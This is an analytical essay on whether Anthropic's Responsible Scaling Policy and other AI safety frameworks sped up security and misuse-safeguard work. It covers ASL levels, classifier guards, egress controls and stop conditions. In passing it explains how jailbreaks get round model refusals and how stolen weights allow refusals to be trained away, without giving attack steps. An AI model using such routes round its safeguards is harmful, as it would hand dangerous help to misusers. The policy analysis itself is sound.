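# Do safety frameworks push AI developers to build security and safeguards sooner?

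## Safety frameworks and the claim that they speed up protective work

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out in advance which protections a model must have once it can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had published frameworks by December 2025.

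A safety framework is meant to keep a company from releasing something it cannot control. Anthropic says its own framework also affects its work long before any dangerous model exists. By its account, having told the public which protections it will need leads the company to hire security staff and build safeguards sooner than it otherwise would. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function".

### One rule, worked through

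Under one rule in these safety frameworks, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then the developer must have safeguards against misuse and security against theft that meet a stated standard. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise frameworks of this kind in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, calls such rules "if-then commitments" in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

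The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the relevant threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. Anthropic first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full, meaning either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. If it is, Anthropic runs a full round of tests. Unless Anthropic can then show that the model falls well short of the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it. A company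 can therefore be required to apply the protections without establishing that its model is dangerous, as Anthropic was in May 2025.

The "then" is an AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered set of protections that Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-2 is the baseline and ASL-3 is the next level up. Each level has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by the model's users, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model weights. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model.

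Preventing misuse takes both safeguards and security. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that get round the refusal. (A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a field.) Guarding the weights does little to prevent misuse if any subscriber can jailbreak the model. Even good safeguards do little if the weights can be stolen, because anyone who holds them can train the refusals away on their own computers.

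To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic must show through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It must also find and fix new jailbreaks quickly. Its main tool is classifier guards, separate models that screen prompts and answers and block dangerous content. In October 2024 plans, reproduced on its policy update page (2026), Anthropic described a classifier that rescores an answer continuously as the model writes it, so that users wait less.

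The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be well protected against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, state programmes that cast a wide net, and its own employees if they have no access to the systems that process the model weights. It does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable means. Anthropic expected the standard to require 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or something close to it. Much of the effort went into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave a secure system and so make copying a very large file slow and noticeable. The research organisation RAND has a separate scale for weight security, SL1 to SL5, which also grades defences by the strength of the attacker they should stop.

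A stop condition is a clause that requires training or release to wait if the protections are not ready in time. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a shortfall in misuse safeguards blocked release but not further training, while a shortfall in security blocked the training of any model at least as capable as the one that triggered the rule. Anthropic could cover either shortfall with interim measures that gave the same assurance, and it expected to need the harshest remedies, withdrawing a model or deleting its weights, only rarely.

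A safety framework doesn't have to include conditions for halting work. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine had them for deployment and eight had them for development. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026. Even before then, a footnote allowed the company to lower its protections if competitors were not meeting similar standards, as Williams and Freund (2026) note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

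### Timeline

- 19 September 2023: version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP takes effect, with a commitment to pause training or delay release if protections fall behind.
- 26 September 2023: METR publishes the general idea for other developers to adopt.
- May 2024: sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks.
- September 2024: by this date OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published theirs.
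- 15 October 2024: version 2.0 of the RSP takes effect, and Anthropic publishes non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards.
- 31 March 2025: version 2.1 adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.
- 14 May 2025: version 2.2 narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must withstand.
- May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections.
- December 2025: METR counts twelve published frameworks and compares them with new rules in California and the European Union.
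- 24 February 2026: version 3.0 replaces the pause commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap (a public list of dated, non-binding safety goals) and Risk Reports (periodic assessments of the risk from Anthropic's models and of the protections in place).
- 2 April 2026: version 3.1 clarifies the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic reports that it has met two Roadmap goals.
- 29 April 2026: version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing Anthropic, call for outside review of Risk Reports.
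- 26 May 2026: version 3.3 revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

### What the claim amounts to

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it recalled that it had hoped the policy would speed up progress on safeguards by compelling the company to treat them as requirements for training and launching models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes Anthropic's models would not be as resistant to jailbreaks, in the fields that the classifiers cover, without "something very much like the RSP".

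A safety framework is a forcing function only if protective work was done earlier or better than it would have been without the framework. Suppose a firm signs a fire-safety pledge in March and has sprinklers by June. If the landlord had already ordered the sprinklers in January, the pledge had no effect, even if the firm was sincere. A framework's effect on the timing of a safeguard is the difference between the date the safeguard went live and the date it would have gone live at the same company without the framework. Nobody can observe the second date, so every argument about forcing functions depends on how to estimate it. A framework could also delay a safeguard, if the company took its own threshold as permission to wait.

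"Without the framework" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the company has no policy at all, or that it has the same policy minus the stop condition. The choice matters because proponents have offered different mechanisms. In its September 2023 announcement, Anthropic emphasized the pause rule, which gave the company a reason to solve safety problems in order "to unlock further scaling". Karnofsky emphasizes embarrassment: a company will work hard to avoid missing a standard that it has publicly tied to safety, whether or not the commitment is ironclad. If he is right, a list of public goals might have much of the same effect. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) adds a third mechanism, planning. To write a framework at all, a company must decide which protections it most urgently needs to improve.

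### Rival causes

Factors other than a safety framework could have led the company to do the same protective work. Its model weights became more valuable to thieves, business customers wanted assurances, lawmakers began to set requirements, incidents alarmed the company, the company grew, and some of its staff would have done the work anyway.

Companies have a commercial reason to protect model weights, since a better model is worth more to a competitor or a foreign government whether or not it can answer questions about pathogens. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) promised to treat weights as core intellectual property even at ASL-2, and noted that it was keeping to commitments made earlier that year. Some tightening of weight security was therefore already under way when the policy appeared. But the commercial motive explains the security half of the if-then rule much better than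 the safeguards half, because the risk of theft gives a company no reason to build a classifier for questions about biology.

A customer such as a bank that sends confidential documents to a model cares mainly about protecting those documents, and the measures that do so overlap only partly with those that protect the model's weights. Still, Anthropic's October 2024 plans list contractual commitments, along with regulations and statutes, among the obligations its security programme had to meet.

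The effect of law is harder to separate out. Companies prepare for rules they see coming, so a safeguard that predates a statute may still be partly a response to it. The laws are also partly a product of the frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of their own, and both Anthropic and Williams and Freund say that the voluntary policies helped to shape it. Legal pressure is therefore a rival cause when assessing whether a company's own policy sped up its work, but an assessment of what frameworks did for the whole industry should credit them with part of the law's effect.

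An incident, such as a theft or a widely reported jailbreak, can change a company's security budget within days, but it cannot have prompted work that was already in progress. Growth can also add security staff without any change in priorities. A company that keeps 6% of its staff on security has 60 people in that work when it employs 1,000 and 180 when it employs 3,000. A larger headcount is therefore weak evidence of a change in priorities unless security's share of staff is also known.

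The last rival explanation, and probably the most awkward for Anthropic's claim, is that the people who wrote the policy were already worried about misuse and might have pushed for the same safeguards without it. Version 1.0 contains some evidence for this. In it, Anthropic reported that Claude.ai, its programming interface and its distribution partners were already using a classifier to identify harmful prompts and answers. The idea therefore didn't come from the RSP, but the RSP might explain how much stronger the later classifiers became, and how soon.

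### Three questions

Arguments about safety frameworks often conflate three questions that need separate evidence: whether developers did the protective work, whether a framework caused them to do it, and whether the work reduced risk.

Test results, audits and detailed reports on safeguards can show whether the work was done, since that depends on the current state of a company's systems. This evidence counts for more when outsiders produce it, but much of what is public comes from the developers themselves. Williams and Freund remark that even under the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

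It is harder to show that a framework caused protective work to happen sooner. The best evidence would be internal records from the time, such as a hiring request from 2024 that cites the ASL-3 deadline. A comparison within one company would also help. If the framework sped up the work, the protections it names should have advanced faster than similar ones it leaves out, whereas company growth should have advanced both. Comparisons between companies are weaker than they look, because most of the obvious comparison firms also adopted frameworks, some of them modelled on Anthropic's. Cases where the schedule slipped are also informative, because they show whether a company finishes the work or amends the requirement. Staff testimony is valuable because the people in the meetings know which arguments won, but they can only guess what would have happened without the framework, and those at Anthropic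 have a stake in the answer.

Risk depends on the attackers as much as on the safeguards. To show that safeguards reduced risk, one would need evidence that the model gives real help to someone who wants a weapon, that the safeguards block that help, and that the effort did not displace something more useful. The first point is still unsettled for biological weapons. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but neither those tests nor an extensive laboratory trial showed that the risk is high. On the third point, Karnofsky is himself unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort, and he worries that focusing on weights and egress controls led Anthropic to underinvest in ordinary security.

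## How a written commitment could change what a company builds

When METR made the case for safety frameworks in September 2023, it started by distinguishing general principles about caution from a plan of work. METR argued that a developer that adopts a framework has to decide which dangerous capabilities it could not yet handle, which tests matter most, and which protections to improve first. METR wanted each policy to cover what the company would do if the protections were late, and how outsiders could check that it had kept its word. Because such a policy restricts a developer only if dangerous capabilities appear, METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky adds that a sceptic might expect such a policy to involve little more than running some tests. METR did not think voluntary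 policies would be enough to contain the risk, and saw them partly as practice for regulation.

A plan can still sit in a drawer. Proponents have described several mechanisms that might make a company carry it out on time.

### What might make the rule bite

The most direct mechanism is a release gate, a rule that the company may not launch without the safeguard. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive recommended a similar approach to other developers (Amodei, 2023). He advised them to turn the protections into product and research requirements, so that they shape team roadmaps and hiring, and to make clear that a missed deadline would affect the company's ability to train and ship models. If a product team cannot launch until a classifier for biology questions works, it has a reason to lend engineers to the project. Without a gate, the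 classifier is the safeguards team's concern, and the product team sees it mainly as a source of delay and wrongly blocked customers.

A commitment to pause pushes a company to build safeguards sooner only if its staff believe at the time that the company would keep it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he does not believe that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy of this sort. But one commenter under his essay reports hearing from Anthropic employees, on more than a dozen occasions, that the RSP bound the company to the mast. This is hearsay, but if it is right, many of them may have planned as though the company would pause.

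The embarrassment of missing a public standard can motivate a company even if missing it wouldn't force the company to stop training. Karnofsky expects this pressure to reach individuals through annoyed leaders and performance reviews, though he concedes that it is weaker than the threat of having to stop. It also depends on outsiders being able to tell when the company has missed the standard, which is easier if the company promised to have a classifier running by 1 June than if it promised "strong" safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies heavily on this kind of pressure to get the company to meet its non-binding Roadmap goals.

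Karnofsky thinks that most of the old policy's force came from common knowledge, meaning that everyone at the company knew leadership had publicly declared a goal and knew that everyone else knew it. This might matter for jailbreak resistance because the work is divided among many people. Different groups have to build the classifiers into the production systems, reduce their running costs, deal with customers whose harmless questions get blocked, and decide who deserves an exemption. The cloud companies that also sell access to the models have to run the same classifiers. These people have different managers and different views of what is dangerous, and each one's work is worth little if the others don't do theirs. For example, even an excellent classifier on Anthropic's own website doesn't stop an attacker who can reach the same model through a partner that doesn't use the classifier. A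 shared goal gives each team some assurance that its effort won't be wasted.

Publishing the goal prevents leaders from quietly dropping it when it becomes inconvenient. A firm private memo from the chief executive might still coordinate the same teams. Amodei says that he spent 10 to 20% of his time on the RSP for three months and that a co-founder spent half of theirs, which showed employees that leadership was serious. A private policy could have sent that signal too.

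Somebody also has to notice when one team's decision endangers the goal. At Anthropic, this is the Responsible Scaling Officer's job. According to Amodei, the company already had an officer in 2023 who was responsible for compliance and reported to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the policy was a formal directive of the board. Karnofsky, who advised the officer, says that the officer is involved in many decisions that could weaken resistance to jailbreaks and meets regularly with people across departments. An engineer with no authority over the product team can therefore take a dispute to someone who has it. How much this helps depends on who makes the final decisions. Another commenter points out that under version 3.0 of the policy, the chief executive and the officer decide whether to release a model, and that the text does not require them to follow the company's own written finding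 on whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

The last mechanism is the duty to explain. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, Karnofsky says, when someone has proposed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to justify the change in the next update. The duty affects small decisions that would never trigger a stop condition, and the company can still go ahead when it has a good reason. METR wanted similar discipline for the policies themselves, so that no company could change one in a rushed or opaque way. But because the company writes its own explanations, the duty will deter changes that staff would be ashamed to defend much more than changes they can make sound reasonable.

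### Four ways to satisfy the rule

Suppose a new model is close to a capability threshold and the required safeguard isn't ready. The company can finish the safeguard, hold the model back, conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold, or amend the standard so that its existing protections are enough. All four keep the company in compliance, but the rule is meant to encourage only the first two. Of those, only the first gets the safeguard finished sooner, while holding the model back keeps it from users until the safeguard is ready.

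Tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic found with biological weapons, so a company has a lot of room to judge that it has not. Karnofsky says that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

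A stricter gate makes this problem worse because it gives everyone more reason to avoid a finding that would trigger it. Putting the burden of proof on the company, as version 2.2 of the RSP did, helps because doubt then triggers the protections. But the company will sometimes act on false alarms, and METR warned in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs without constantly raising false alarms.

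A company can always amend the standard because it wrote the standard itself. METR's original proposal included a version of this. If other developers were pressing ahead dangerously and a company had exhausted the alternatives, it might continue scaling, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. A company can also set the bar low from the start. Anthropic had left the protections for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and it says that it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and openly restructured the policy instead. The effect on the safeguard may be much the same either way, because the company no longer has to build it by the time it reaches the threshold, but outsiders can object to a change made openly.

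### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company plans to launch a model next year, and starting work on a safeguard now would cost $5 million. There is a 40% chance that the company's rule will require the safeguard at launch. If it does, and the company has waited, the launch will slip by eight weeks at $10 million a week. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.4 × $80 million, or $32 million, so spending $5 million now to avoid it is clearly worthwhile.

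Now suppose that management, faced with the delay, would amend the rule nine times out of ten. The delay would then happen only a tenth as often, and the expected loss from waiting would fall to $3.2 million. That is less than the cost of starting early, so the company does better to wait, and the rule no longer affects its schedule even though it is still published.

Amending might have a cost of its own, though, in lost trust or in staff who leave. Call that cost R. The expected loss from waiting becomes

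0.4 × (0.1 × $80 million + 0.9 × R),

which comes to $3.2 million plus 0.36 × R. It exceeds $5 million only if R does. So in this example, starting early pays only if amending the rule costs the company more than $5 million in reputation.

A soft commitment might be enough to bring forward a modest piece of engineering but not a very expensive one. Even if amending the rule cost nothing, starting early on a cheap safeguard would pay off as long as the company was more than about 16% likely to enforce the rule. If the early start cost $30 million, that likelihood would have to be about 94%.

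If the company judged that the threshold had not been reached, the calculation would be the same as for amending the commitment, except that R would probably be smaller, because outsiders can read an amendment but usually cannot see the test results the company argued over.

The calculation also assumes that the company has a single decision-maker and a single budget. In practice, the $5 million might come out of the safeguards team's budget, while the sales team would bear the $80 million. A safeguards manager who looks only at the team's own budget will wait, however firm the gate is. Common knowledge and an officer with real authority could matter a great deal, because they give someone a reason to compare the two sums.

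### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky concludes from his experience at Anthropic that the best forcing function sets "an ambitious but achievable target". The original RSP instead based its targets on what protections would make the risk from a given threat low, whether or not anyone could build them in time. Some of the resulting goals were achievable, but he now thinks others were far from it. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a faster time if he tries for a personal record than if he tries for a world record.

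The invented company shows why this could be right even for a perfectly firm rule. Suppose an early start has only a 10% chance of getting the safeguard ready on time, and a failed attempt does nothing to shorten the delay. Spending $5 million then saves only $3.2 million on average, so the company does better to wait and hope the requirement never applies, just as it would if it didn't expect the rule to be enforced.

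However, if a company sets achievable targets by asking its teams what they can manage, it may end up publishing a list of things they would have done anyway. It could then meet every goal on time without the policy having sped up any of the work. Karnofsky also wants goals to be robustly beneficial, meaning they still look worthwhile when the company knows more. He admits that it is easy to set a goal that sounds good at the time and looks much more doubtful later.

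He gives three warnings about badly chosen targets. First, if the people who have to implement a requirement find it unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its wording and neglect its purpose. For example, if a rule required staff to review every flagged conversation within a day, a team could comply by flagging fewer conversations. Second, he worries about distorted risk assessment, and he describes pressure that extended to declaring the company's protections on track to be strong enough. This is arguably the most serious danger, because a company uses the same assessments for many other decisions, which the bias will also affect. Third, safety-minded employees often do much of the work that a framework creates, so a poorly chosen requirement takes up time they might have spent on something more useful.

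These warnings reflect Karnofsky's aim of getting the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", which he holds partly because he expects large burdens with small benefits to provoke a backlash against safety work in general. But someone who puts no value on the company's business, and does not trust it to do the right thing, will prefer rigid rules and accept some waste.

### Can a company bind itself with a rule it can rewrite?

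A commenter under Karnofsky's essay objects that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The commenter imagines a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then a week later invokes a clause that lets it revise the privacy policy and sends the messages to random third parties. Users would not be reassured to learn that the clause had always been there.

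Karnofsky replies that "we can revise anytime" does not describe what happened. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and Anthropic released it in February 2026 after what he calls a very long and effortful process. He would like revisions to remain somewhat difficult, though less so than this one. He is not a neutral witness, since his Carnegie Endowment paper discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has, through his spouse, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, a year is much longer than the eight-week launch delay in the worked example. If amending a rule really takes a year, a company cannot do it at the last minute to save a launch, so the rule will hold for near deadlines even if the company eventually weakens it.

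But that year went into rewriting the whole policy. Narrower changes can come much closer to a deadline. Anthropic, for example, reduced the range of insiders covered by ASL-3 security in the same month it activated the protections. The friction Karnofsky describes may therefore do more to preserve a policy's overall structure than to preserve any single requirement.

Karnofsky and the commenter are also partly arguing about different things. The commenter wants to know whether outsiders could rely on the promise to pause, and it turned out that they could not. Karnofsky is mostly interested in whether the policy changed what staff did while it was in force. It could have done so even though Anthropic later withdrew the promise, because a classifier that engineers built under pressure still works after the pressure has gone. However, the next promise will probably influence staff less, because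 employees who have watched a company abandon one stop condition will think it more likely to abandon another. In the worked example, that higher probability makes starting early no longer worthwhile.

How much an amendment weakens a commitment depends on how much backlash the amendment causes. Karnofsky wishes that people would judge revisions on their merits, so that it is hard to change good policies for bad reasons and easier to fix bad ones. That would be a better system, but outsiders would have to tell good reasons from bad ones, and much of the evidence is inside the company. At present, the backlash seems to vary with the audience. Karnofsky expects that nobody would be alarmed if a company invoked an escape clause like METR's in today's political climate, so there would be almost no backlash from policymakers. It is clearly stronger among people who work on AI safety, several of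 whom commented on his essay to accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise.

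## What Anthropic and its staff say the policy achieved

Anthropic publicly assessed its policy in May 2024, October 2024 and February 2026. Karnofsky published a longer and more critical assessment on the same day as the February 2026 one. Amodei defended the company's wider record in October 2026.

### May 2024: headcount, timelines and the 8%

The earliest account is Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published eight months after the policy took effect. Anthropic wrote that the policy had clarified its priorities and given it a structure for discussing timelines, headcount, tradeoffs and threat models (descriptions of who might do harm with a model, and how). It added that carrying out the policy had brought up questions, projects and dependencies that "might otherwise have taken longer to identify or gone undiscussed".

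With that remark, Anthropic came close to saying that the policy made work happen sooner. A dependency is work that has to be done before other work can be. For example, a company has to build tools that work without direct access to model weights before it can take that access away from its researchers. If it doesn't plan for the restriction until the month it is due, it won't start on the tools until then. So the claim is plausible, but Anthropic didn't name any of the projects or say when it would otherwise have noticed them.

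Anthropic also reported a "surge of effort" on security, with around 8% of its employees working in "security-adjacent areas". It did not define the term or give the share before the policy, so the figure does not show whether security grew much faster than the company as a whole. The 8% is within the 5 to 10% that Anthropic has said it expected ASL-3 security to need. The company may have hired for ASL-3 a year before activating it, which is what a forcing function should cause, or it may have based the estimate on the staff it already had.

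Anthropic expected the share to keep growing "as models become more economically valuable to attackers", which is the commercial motive rather than the policy.

Anthropic's claim about priorities is easier to believe. It wrote that the policy's threat models and security targets had helped the security team decide what to do first and motivate the necessary changes. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to alter every part of employees' daily routines. The company thought the greatest risk was an attacker taking over an employee's device, so the team concentrated on making access to the weights temporary, narrow and subject to a colleague's approval. A security engineer can more easily tell a busy researcher to wait for that approval when company policy requires it. However, Anthropic added that staff took well to these controls because they already reviewed each other's work, so the policy may have had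 little resistance to overcome.

Anthropic called the policy a "powerful rallying point" and said that many teams' objectives connected to it. But teams usually describe their plans, even ones they had already made, in terms of whatever leadership has declared important. The company also said strong executive backing was essential, so it is unclear how much the same executives could have achieved without a written policy. Anthropic made these claims in a post published just before the Seoul summit, when it was trying to persuade other companies to adopt their own frameworks.

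### October 2024: four admitted shortfalls

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of the policy, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without amending the policy, although the text could be read as requiring an amendment. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy, a sixfold increase in scale. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk.

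The shortfalls had nothing to do with hiring, model weight security or classifiers, so they can't show whether the policy sped up protective work. They do show that someone was comparing the company's conduct with the policy closely enough to notice a three-day delay. That checking has some value, because a rule is unlikely to force a company to act if nobody checks whether it is followed.

Anthropic's response to the shortfalls is less encouraging. In three of the four cases it changed or clarified the policy, and it doubled the interval between tests to six months. It argued that the three extra days had produced better tests and that a tighter schedule would lead to rushed ones. Anthropic may well be right, but this is an early example of the company changing a rule it had not met.

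The missing test techniques were probably the most important of the four. If testers don't draw out a model's full ability, the model may appear to fall short of a threshold it has reached, and the protections will come late. An internal team assigned to criticise the company's tests had already commented on this problem in tests of an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had said in May that those comments went to the board.

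In its announcement of version 2.0, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic also repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It withdrew that commitment sixteen months later. Readers therefore have good reason to discount the company's statements about what it will do, though its reports of past actions may still be accurate.

### February 2026: the company's verdict

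By February 2026 Anthropic had gone further, saying that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". Its example was the classifiers it had developed to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. It said it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and at "reasonable costs". It also counted as successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks and that governments had begun to require them.

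Anthropic also reported that the thresholds were too ambiguous to create much agreement about risk, and that governments had acted slowly. It credits the policy with the successes and mostly blames the disappointments on politics and the immature science of testing. This may be accurate, since a company has more control over its own classifiers than over Congress, but most organisations would also explain their results this way. Anthropic does concede one problem with the policy's design, that a single company would find it very hard to put the protections for the higher levels in place.

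The company had emphasised security hiring in 2024, but this time it gave no example from security. It also did not quantify the costs it called reasonable or estimate when the classifiers would have arrived without the policy. Anthropic had a reason, especially that month, to remember the policy as a good motivator, because it cited the policy's success as a forcing function in its case for the new Roadmap, which it hoped would motivate staff in the same way without a commitment to pause.

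### Karnofsky on resistance to jailbreaks

Karnofsky gives much more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* because he advised the teams that did the work. He began spending a lot of time on the RSP about a year after Anthropic adopted it, so he saw the later preparations for ASL-3 firsthand, but not the months in which security staff reached 8% of the company.

He calls resistance to jailbreaks "a partial success story". He says Anthropic's researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, the company's version of classifier guards, largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. He also gives much of the credit to the declared goal, which coordinated the many teams that had to keep adapting the classifiers as the company's products changed. Without that goal, he thinks, only some people would have prioritized the work, and the models would have stayed easy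 to jailbreak.

His best argument that the policy was the cause is in a footnote. He concedes that Anthropic completes other projects that need many departments, but he says this goal was an unusual one for a business to prioritise. Most departments can see the point of a faster or cheaper model, but a filter on biology questions costs money to run and annoys paying customers.

Worried staff might have done the work anyway, and that is harder to rule out. One commenter on the essay, who seems to know Anthropic from the inside but doesn't claim to speak for it, argues that if an AI company ever paused, it would be because it wanted to anyway, for the same reasons that led it to write the policy. The same could be true of building classifiers. Karnofsky's account partly answers this, because worried researchers can build a classifier but can't by themselves get product teams and cloud partners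 to put up with it.

Karnofsky values the episode mainly as proof that the policy can get a company to do something it otherwise wouldn't. He doesn't count the harm in question, novices getting help with chemical and biological weapons, among the highest-stakes risks, which he expects his readers to care about most. He also concedes that the researchers might have spent their time better on something else.

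Another commenter doubts that the classifiers succeeded, believing that about ten hours' work is enough to jailbreak any model, which would hardly delay someone seriously trying to build a weapon. Others replied that the example behind this estimate involved sarin, a chemical weapon outside the scope of the protections Anthropic had announced, and the commenter accepted that the estimate might be wrong. Testing is a better way than testimony to find out how hard the models are to jailbreak, but the results would not explain why Anthropic built the classifiers.

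### Karnofsky on security

Karnofsky calls the effect on security a mixture of success and failure. He credits the RSP with a concerted company-wide effort to reach ASL-3 and with "more aggressive capacity building for security", which he considers good. He is less sure about the focus of that work, which was on a handful of measures, especially egress bandwidth controls. He thinks those controls were a reasonable bet but worries that the emphasis on them and on model weights drew effort away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against attacks of all kinds. For example, keeping every laptop's software up to date helps protect customer data and source code as well as the weights, whereas an egress limit mainly protects the weights.

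If he is right, the policy worked as a forcing function but pushed partly in the wrong direction. He accepts some of the blame because he had emphasised the security of model weights himself.

Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets this lower standard even without egress controls, its most prominent security project.

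The policy's wording supports his account. According to Anthropic, until a May 2025 amendment narrowed the standard, the text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which left room for either reading. A vague target can still speed up work, since people who read it strictly will probably try harder. But if staff disagreed about what met the standard, the claim that the policy got the company to meet it means less.

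Nobody who worked on the security team seems to have published their own account. The nearest thing is hearsay in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying that the company was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers, a goal associated with ASL-4, and was ready to pause if it couldn't. When the commenter called this unachievable, employees recommended deferring to Jason Clinton, the company's security chief. They reported him as saying that Anthropic was on track, though he may have put it differently.

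The commenter tells this story to show that staff were overconfident, and the later rewrite of the policy suggests they were. But the story also partly supports Anthropic's claim, since these employees apparently took the target seriously.

### Amodei's defence in October 2026

In October 2026, a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine reasons to question the company's commitment to safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on X on 21 October with nine decisions of his own that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic.

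Two of Calvin's nine points concerned Anthropic's frameworks. He criticised version 3.0 of the RSP for abandoning the commitment to slow down or stop. He also criticised the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic publishes to comply with California's law, for having no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that the company could have handled three other matters better, including the draft bill.

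Of Amodei's examples, the biology safeguards are the most relevant to the forcing function. He says that despite months of work to reduce false alarms, they still block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about it and competitors use it in their sales pitches. This supports Karnofsky's point that a business would not normally choose such a goal. But when Amodei explains why the safeguards are so strict, he cites worrying results from trials and possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons, which Anthropic blocked. He doesn't mention the RSP. If the danger was reason enough, the company might have built the safeguards without it.

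The omission is only weak evidence, because Amodei was defending the company's sacrifices and did not need to explain how it had organised them. Some of what he cites may also be more recent than the classifiers. In February Anthropic still described the results of biological trials as ambiguous. Later evidence could explain why the company keeps the classifiers strict, but not why it first built them.

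Amodei also says that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. Anyone can verify the release date, but only company records can show when Anthropic first had the models and why it waited. thezvi accepts that Anthropic made real sacrifices in Amodei's examples, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced it to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

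### How much weight the testimony can bear

All the named people who vouch for the policy have a stake in it. Karnofsky has a financial interest through his family ties to Anthropic, and thezvi notes that the company had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026. Karnofsky's and Anthropic's accounts are also not independent of each other, because he led the work on version 3.0 and the company published its February assessment to explain that version. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence.

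They are also estimating an effect they could not observe, and an exchange in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* shows how easy it is to overestimate. One commenter had claimed that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the RSP. Another objected that the policy had provided a framework for much of that work, but that the work didn't necessarily depend on it. The first commenter then suggested that the policy was responsible for perhaps 15 to 20% of the work. That figure is an outsider's guess, but the objection applies equally to the "rallying point" of 2024, because a policy can give existing projects a common name without making any of them happen sooner.

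An admission deserves more weight if it went against the speaker's interest at the time. Karnofsky's complaints about the old policy's rigidity helped him argue for replacing it, and the shortfalls that Anthropic admitted in 2024 became reasons to relax its rules. Karnofsky's doubt about whether resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort is more persuasive, because it weakens his own main example of success. His report that staff disagreed about ASL-3 security is also more persuasive, because it embarrasses the company and anyone can compare it with the text of the policy.

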